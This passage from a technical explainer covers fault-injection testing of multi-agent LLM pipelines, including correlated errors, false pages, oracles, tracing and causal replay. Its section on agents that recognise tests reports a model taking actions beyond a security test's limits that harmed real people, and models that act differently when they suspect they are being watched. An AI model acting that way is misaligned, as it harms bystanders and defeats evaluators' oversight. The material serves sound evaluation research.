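The studies of correlated errors measured naturally occurring overlap. A fault-injection test can create a chosen common cause of errors and show whether the pipeline has any defence against it. At a minimum, the test should include clean runs, runs in which the fault affects one agent, and runs in which it affects all of them.

Researcher agents A, B and C may use different models but share a provider, such as a cloud service or search engine. To test the effect of losing it, the interceptor makes every request to that provider fail from the same moment. If the tester expects only A and B to stop but C stops too, C has a hidden dependency on the provider. A backup can create a new common cause of failure. If all three agents switch to the same backup model, the pipeline keeps answering, but its three votes now come from copies of one model. The tester should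 therefore repeat the independence test while the backup is in use.

**A false document.** The interceptor adds the same page, which gives a false opening year of 1999, to every researcher's search results. Suppose a researcher reports 1999 in 40% of runs when it alone gets the page. If all three researchers got the page and judged it independently, at least two would report 1999 in 35% of runs. A rate of 50% would mean that they tend to believe the page on the same questions. In further runs, each researcher gets a page with a different false year. Each still has the same amount of false evidence, but the wrong votes cannot match, so the pipeline should give no answer more often and a false answer less often than when the pages are identical.

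In the ambiguous-instruction test, the planner asks all three researchers when the bridge was "completed", which could mean when building work ended or when the bridge opened. The tester records which meaning each agent chose and whether any asked for clarification. In comparison runs, the researchers get clear instructions in three different wordings.

An ambiguity arose naturally in Ron and colleagues' experiment. The missile specification left open whether programs should measure an angle directly or through its complement. Both methods give the same result in exact arithmetic, but the required comparison function allows for rounding, so they can differ when an angle is very close to the limit. Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program and failed on some of these inputs. An ambiguity in shared instructions causes a common failure only if several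 agents resolve it the same wrong way, so the tester should try the ambiguity on the models the pipeline actually uses.

Common causes can also enter a test by accident. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, some runs used an older version of the prompt. After they subtracted the average error on each question, the errors of agents in the same team were still correlated, by up to 0.65, because each team had used one version throughout. Within a single run, almost no correlation remained. To separate hard questions from causes that affect one run, a tester can compare how often agents A and B both fail in the same run with how often A fails in one run and B fails in another run of the same question. If joint failures are more common in the same run, something in the run affects both agents.

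To estimate how often common causes occur (3% in the worked example), the tester needs records of real outages, false pages and misunderstood instructions.

### Panels with different evidence

Varying the models gives little protection against a false page that every agent reads. A designer can also give the researchers different evidence, for example by having A search news archives, B search official records and C search engineering journals. The table gives the likely effect of two common causes on four kinds of panel. The causes are a false page and a phrase that one model tends to misread wherever it appears.

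| Panel | False page | Phrase that one model misreads |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same pages | All agents may repeat it | All agents may misread it |
| Different models, same pages | All agents may repeat it | Other models may outvote the error |
| Same model, different pages | Only one agent reads it | All agents may misread it |
| Different models, different pages | Only one agent reads it | Other models may outvote the error |

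The tester can check these predictions by running all four panels on the same questions with the same injected faults. The panels' accuracy without injected faults also matters, as does the accuracy of the best single agent.

Agents that read different pages may still rely on the same source. For example, a news report and an encyclopedia may both have copied a year from one press release. The tester can measure this dependence by changing the year in the release and in every page that copied it, then counting how many researcher agents change their answers.

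Separate sources may also make agents less accurate, because some must use poorer material. Suppose two agents that share all their sources are each wrong 10% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.4. Both are wrong on 4.6% of questions, by Gorbett and colleagues' formula. If separate sources lower the correlation to 0.1 but raise each error rate to 15%, both are wrong on 3.5%, so the change is worthwhile. If the error rates rise to 20%, both are wrong on 5.6%, which is worse than with shared sources.

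## Judging the outcome and finding the cause

To compare clean and faulted runs, a tester needs to know which runs succeeded. Software engineers call a method for deciding this an oracle. The oracle problem is that a correct result is often hard to specify or verify. It is easy to check whether a program has sorted a list, but if the Øresund pipeline answers, "Traffic began in 2000, a year after building work ended," the tester has to work out which event the year refers to, and perhaps whether the pipeline had any grounds for it.

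### Four ways to judge a run

| Method | What it wrongly passes | What it wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Executable check: code compares the final records with the expected ones | Harmful actions outside the records it compares | A valid result that its author did not foresee |
| Evidence contract: code checks that the deciding agent had the required support | False evidence in the right form | A right answer reached by another sound route |
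| Known answer: the tester looks up the answer beforehand | Answers from memory or luck | Right answers, if the key is wrong or out of date |
| Model grader: a language model judges the answer | Fluent, plausible errors | Right answers in unusual wording |

Executable checks suit tasks that leave a record. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used one for OpsWorld, a simulated back office in which agents refund customers, cancel orders and correct stock levels. They first tested the checker on 720 tasks. A program that carried out the expected actions passed every task, and an agent that did nothing failed every task. Any oracle should pass a test like this, although the test would not reveal a mistake in the expected actions.

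An evidence contract is a written list of what an evidence check requires, such as two reports that give the same event and year, each with a supporting sentence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) suggests that missing support is a more common problem than misreading. It lists 567 traces with weak, fabricated or unsupported evidence and 300 in which agents ignored or did not share a relevant result, but only 14 in which they misread one. Code can catch a fabricated quotation by searching for it in the recorded page, but this search does not detect errors in the page itself.

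Checking answers against known facts may not reveal a fault if the model has memorized those facts. For example, a model that remembers when a bridge opened may still answer correctly when the search tool is broken. Testers can avoid this by asking about an invented bridge described on simulated web pages.

For many prose answers, a model grader is the only affordable choice. Its mistakes usually make a fault look milder. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the grader passes and b the share of right answers that it fails. If both are the same in clean and faulted runs, then

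measured fall in success = true fall × (1 − a − b)

If the grader passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 5% of correct ones, a true fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% is measured as a fall from 80% to 72.5%. The fault may also change the grader's error rates. If the grader reads the same false page as the researcher agents and passes 40% of the wrong answers in the faulted runs, the measured fall shrinks to 1.5 points. The tester should therefore have people mark a sample of both clean and faulted runs. Adding more model graders helps less than it might seem, because their errors are correlated. *Causal Agent Replay* recommends fixed rules over model graders for any result that people will rely on.

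### Four outcomes

A success rate treats very different runs alike. Suppose two versions of the pipeline each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly under the same fault, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Meaning | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Right answer with the required evidence | 65 | 40 |
| Lucky success | Right answer without that evidence | 5 | 30 |
| Open failure | No right answer, and the pipeline reported a problem | 25 | 5 |
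| Silent failure | Wrong result, and no step reported an error | 5 | 25 |

Version 2 gives users five times as many wrong answers without warning. Its lucky successes also indicate a problem, as do the runs in which Zhou and colleagues' agents accepted wrong evidence but still completed the task. A repair that turns silent failures into open ones leaves the success rate unchanged, so a tester who tracks only that rate would see no benefit.

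An agent's account of how a run ended is a poor substitute for an oracle. In OpsWorld, 31 first attempts reached the step limit, but the agent had already completed the task in 26 of them.

### Recording a run as linked spans

Once the tester knows that a run failed, they need to find out where. Distributed tracing records each operation as a span, with its start time, duration, status and a link to the operation that caused it. The spans of one run form a trace. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording spans.

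*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that adds tracing and fault injection to an existing agent system. In the Øresund pipeline, a span for the whole run would contain spans for each agent's steps, which would contain its model calls and searches. When researcher C sends a report, the tool can attach the trace's identifiers to the message, which links C's sending span to the verifier's receiving span. It also stores a fingerprint of the text, so a tester can check whether the message changed on the way.

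The tool injects faults at the points where it records spans. It can delay, drop or shorten a message, and make a tool or model call slow, unavailable or malformed. It keeps the affected span in its usual place in the trace and marks it with the fault type and the rule that triggered the fault. It cannot yet inject plausible false answers.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tried the tool on a two-agent demonstration and on ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. They ran 30 tasks five times per condition, adding a one-second delay to either a model call or a message between agents, and divided the extra running time by the injected delay. In the demonstration, the mean ratio was 1.05 for the model call and 1.30 for the message. In ChatDev, the mean was 48 for the model call and 59 for the message, with medians of 14 and 7.

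They conclude that small delays can cascade through later steps. That may be partly true, but the gap between means and medians suggests that a few very slow runs dominate the ChatDev averages. In those runs, ChatDev's agents may also have taken longer routes for reasons unrelated to the delay. Comparing two sets of clean runs would show how large the ratio can get with no delay. The tool does not yet compare traces or rank possible causes, so users have to read the traces themselves.

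### Hiding the fault from a diagnostician

The tester can also remove the mark from the span, ask a person or program to find the fault from the rest of the trace, and check the answer against the mark. Zhang, Li and colleagues built a benchmark this way in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (August 2026). They gave five agent systems five inputs each and ran every input once without a fault and once with each of ten faults, for 275 runs in total. All the agents used Qwen3.5-9B. An automated audit compared each faulted trace with the clean run of the same input to confirm that the fault had left a sign in the trace.

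Five models then tried to diagnose the runs by ranking ten possible faults and a "no fault" option. For each of the two strongest models, the table shows how many times out of 25 runs the right fault was among its top three guesses.

| Injected fault | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 25 | 24 |
| Timeout between agents | 20 | 23 |
| Slow reply between agents | 13 | 7 |
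| Slow tool | 9 | 11 |
| Same tool call repeated | 6 | 2 |
| Call reaches the wrong tool | 5 | 3 |
| Task reaches the wrong agent | 3 | 10 |
| Oversized reply | 1 | 0 |
| Altered tool output | 5 | 4 |
| Bypassed guardrail (a check that should block a request) | 1 | 1 |

DeepSeek's first guess at the fault was right in 24.8% of the faulted runs. The four Qwen models' first guesses were right in 13.6% to 19.2%, and random guessing would be right in 9%. DeepSeek's top three guesses included the right fault 34% of the time, only slightly better than the 27% expected from three random guesses. DeepSeek named the right component in 31% of the runs that had one, and both the right component and the right fault in 22%. AgentChaos's diagnosis results were better but still poor.

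Surprisingly, the diagnosticians overlooked most repeated calls and 15-second tool delays, even though they received a summary with one line per span that included its duration and the number of identical calls. Ordinary code could probably find many of these faults by applying thresholds. Zhang and colleagues left a comparison with such code to future work.

A matched clean trace helped with faults that show up as a change in size or speed. It raised Qwen3-14B's top-three score by 55 points for oversized replies and 35 points for slow tools. It did not help with bypassed guardrails, because a forged approval looks just like a real one. It also lowered the scores for altered output.

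None of these models used for diagnosis is among today's best, and stronger ones may do better. But a single diagnosis would still need checking. When Zhang and colleagues reran DeepSeek on the same traces, its first guess changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

### Removing the fault and running again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence just by reading a finished transcript. Causal replay tests the suspected cause directly. If the Øresund pipeline answered 1999 and the tester suspects C's report, the steps are:

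1. Restore the pipeline to its state just before the verifier received the report.
2. Replace the report with a correct one and let the verifier and writer run live, several times.
3. Restore the same state, leave the original report in place and run the same number of times.
4. Compare the two success rates.

The runs in step 3 serve as a placebo. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed OpsWorld runs at random steps without fixing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. One successful replay is therefore weak evidence that the tester has found the cause. At that rate, five successes in a row would happen by chance only about once in 600 attempts.

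Canale and Soulis used this method in October to compare 13 models as diagnosticians. Each model read 62 failed runs by smaller agents and proposed one replacement action per run. They continued each run five times with the replacement and five times with a placebo at the same step, then subtracted the placebo's success rate from the replacement's to get the score. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

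The placebo has to start at the same step as the repair. In one failed run, most models replaced an email at step 43, and nearly all of those repairs succeeded five times out of five, compared with one in five for the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, which never worked, while the placebo at that step succeeded three times out of five. A tester who checked all 44 steps of the run at the usual 5% significance level would expect about two harmless steps to look like causes by chance.

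Agreement among the diagnosing models is not a reliable guide either. GPT-6 Astra matched the other models' most common choice of step more often than any other model did, but it ranked eighth when Canale and Soulis scored the repairs.

When a run is replayed from an early step, the agent also makes every later decision again. A harmless step can then appear to matter just because the agent got a second chance at the real mistake. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore locates the cause at the latest step where making the decision again still clearly changes the outcome.

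Some failures have two causes. Suppose the false year passes only because B and C both report it. Correcting either report prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible and the two effects add up to twice the total. *Causal Agent Replay* divides responsibility using the Shapley value, which averages the effect of correcting a step over the different combinations of other steps that the tester might already have corrected. Here, B and C would each get half. In a simulated case with two equal causes and a total effect of 0.91, the software assigned them 0.44 and 0.45. Its published validation uses only simulated cases.

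### Checking the replay itself

A replay is informative only if the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, then restored each several times. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference.

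The final grade was the same in every case, so a tester who compared only outcomes would have missed the error. The experiment used a fixed program in place of a model, so it doesn't show how much such errors would change an agent's behaviour. It does show that the tester should compare a restored run with the original, not just with other restored runs. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) likewise separates deciding which reconstructed contexts are fit for analysis from searching for a cause.

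The tester also has to undo everything the fault changed. If C saved 1999 to shared memory before reporting it, correcting the report leaves the false year in memory, so the replay measures only the effect of the report. To measure the whole effect of the false page, the tester has to restart from before C read it.

The number of replays matters even when the state is right. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) repeats the original action at least three times to measure ordinary variation. But it labels a step as having an effect whenever the average outcomes differ at all, which can happen by chance with so few runs.

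### Agents that recognise a test

A language agent may behave differently if it suspects that someone staged the fault, unlike a disk, which responds to a power loss the same way whether or not it was deliberate.

Asking an agent how it would handle a fault is no substitute for injecting the fault, because its answer may not match its behaviour. In a July 2026 security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's limits that affected real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43. In a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed the situation with simulated tools and told the model in various ways that the people were real. This barely changed its behaviour, although the model often said, when asked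 directly, that continuing would do harm.

The technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two beliefs that can distort a test. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may take risks it would otherwise avoid, which makes it look worse than it is. An agent that thinks someone is testing its conduct may be more careful than usual, which makes it look better.

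In 89% of runs on a wider set of simulated security tasks, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and each of the six other models did so in less than 10%. Newer Anthropic models broke the limits less often than Mythos 5 but suspected a test of their conduct more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement was real. These counts include only what the models wrote, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

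Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic showed signs of this. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model writes that nothing is real.

All this evidence comes from security tasks or ordinary use, and none of it measures how agents respond to staged lost messages or false pages. The same distortion could still affect those tests. If a fake page about the Øresund Bridge looks planted, C may check it unusually carefully, which would make the pipeline look more robust than it is. C may also stop checking and report whatever it finds if it concludes that the whole web is simulated.

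A tester can count how often agents mention a test or fabricated results, separately for clean and faulted runs. If they do so mainly in faulted runs, the injected fault probably reveals the test. If they do so equally in both, the cause is more likely the environment. Removing obvious clues may not be enough to hide the test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a closed test environment had worked out the organisation's name despite countermeasures.

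Injecting faults collected from the pipeline's normal work makes a test more realistic and harder to recognise. The tester should leave these faults unchanged and inject them about as often as they occur in normal work. The collection will tend to miss silent faults, because people save the faults they notice. To find silent faults, the tester has to check a random sample of apparently successful runs by hand. Real faults also do not make an artificial environment look real, so some tests should run on live traffic if the possible harm is small and reversible.

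### What a test report should state

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and see what it left out. The table shows a possible report, with invented figures, for the earlier example in which the interceptor drops C's message.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models and versions | Exact version and settings of each agent's model, and the dates of the runs |
| Topology | Planner to A, B and C; all three to the verifier; verifier to writer; two votes needed |
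| Faults applied | C's report dropped once on each of 100 questions; all 100 drops took effect |
| Oracle | Code compared the year with a known answer and checked for two supporting reports |
| Clean success rate | 80 of 100 |
| Loss with the fault | 16 of 80, or 20% (95% interval 13% to 30%) |
| Loss on a second clean run | 8 of 80, or 10% (5% to 19%) |
| Outcomes with the fault | 66 recoveries, 4 lucky successes, 27 open failures, 3 silent failures |
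| Cost | 14 model calls per question with or without the fault; median time up from 40 to 95 seconds |
| Signs of test recognition | Mentioned in 2 clean runs and 3 faulted runs |
| Faults not tested | False reports, a faulty planner, a false page that all researchers read, two faults at once |

The comparison covers only 80 questions, so the ten-point difference between the two losses could be due to chance, and the report should say so. The 27 open failures and the longer wait suggest a loss of liveness, which a designer might address with a shorter deadline or a fourth researcher. The last row matters most to anyone deciding whether to rely on the pipeline, because a verifier that handles a missing report from C may still pass a false one.
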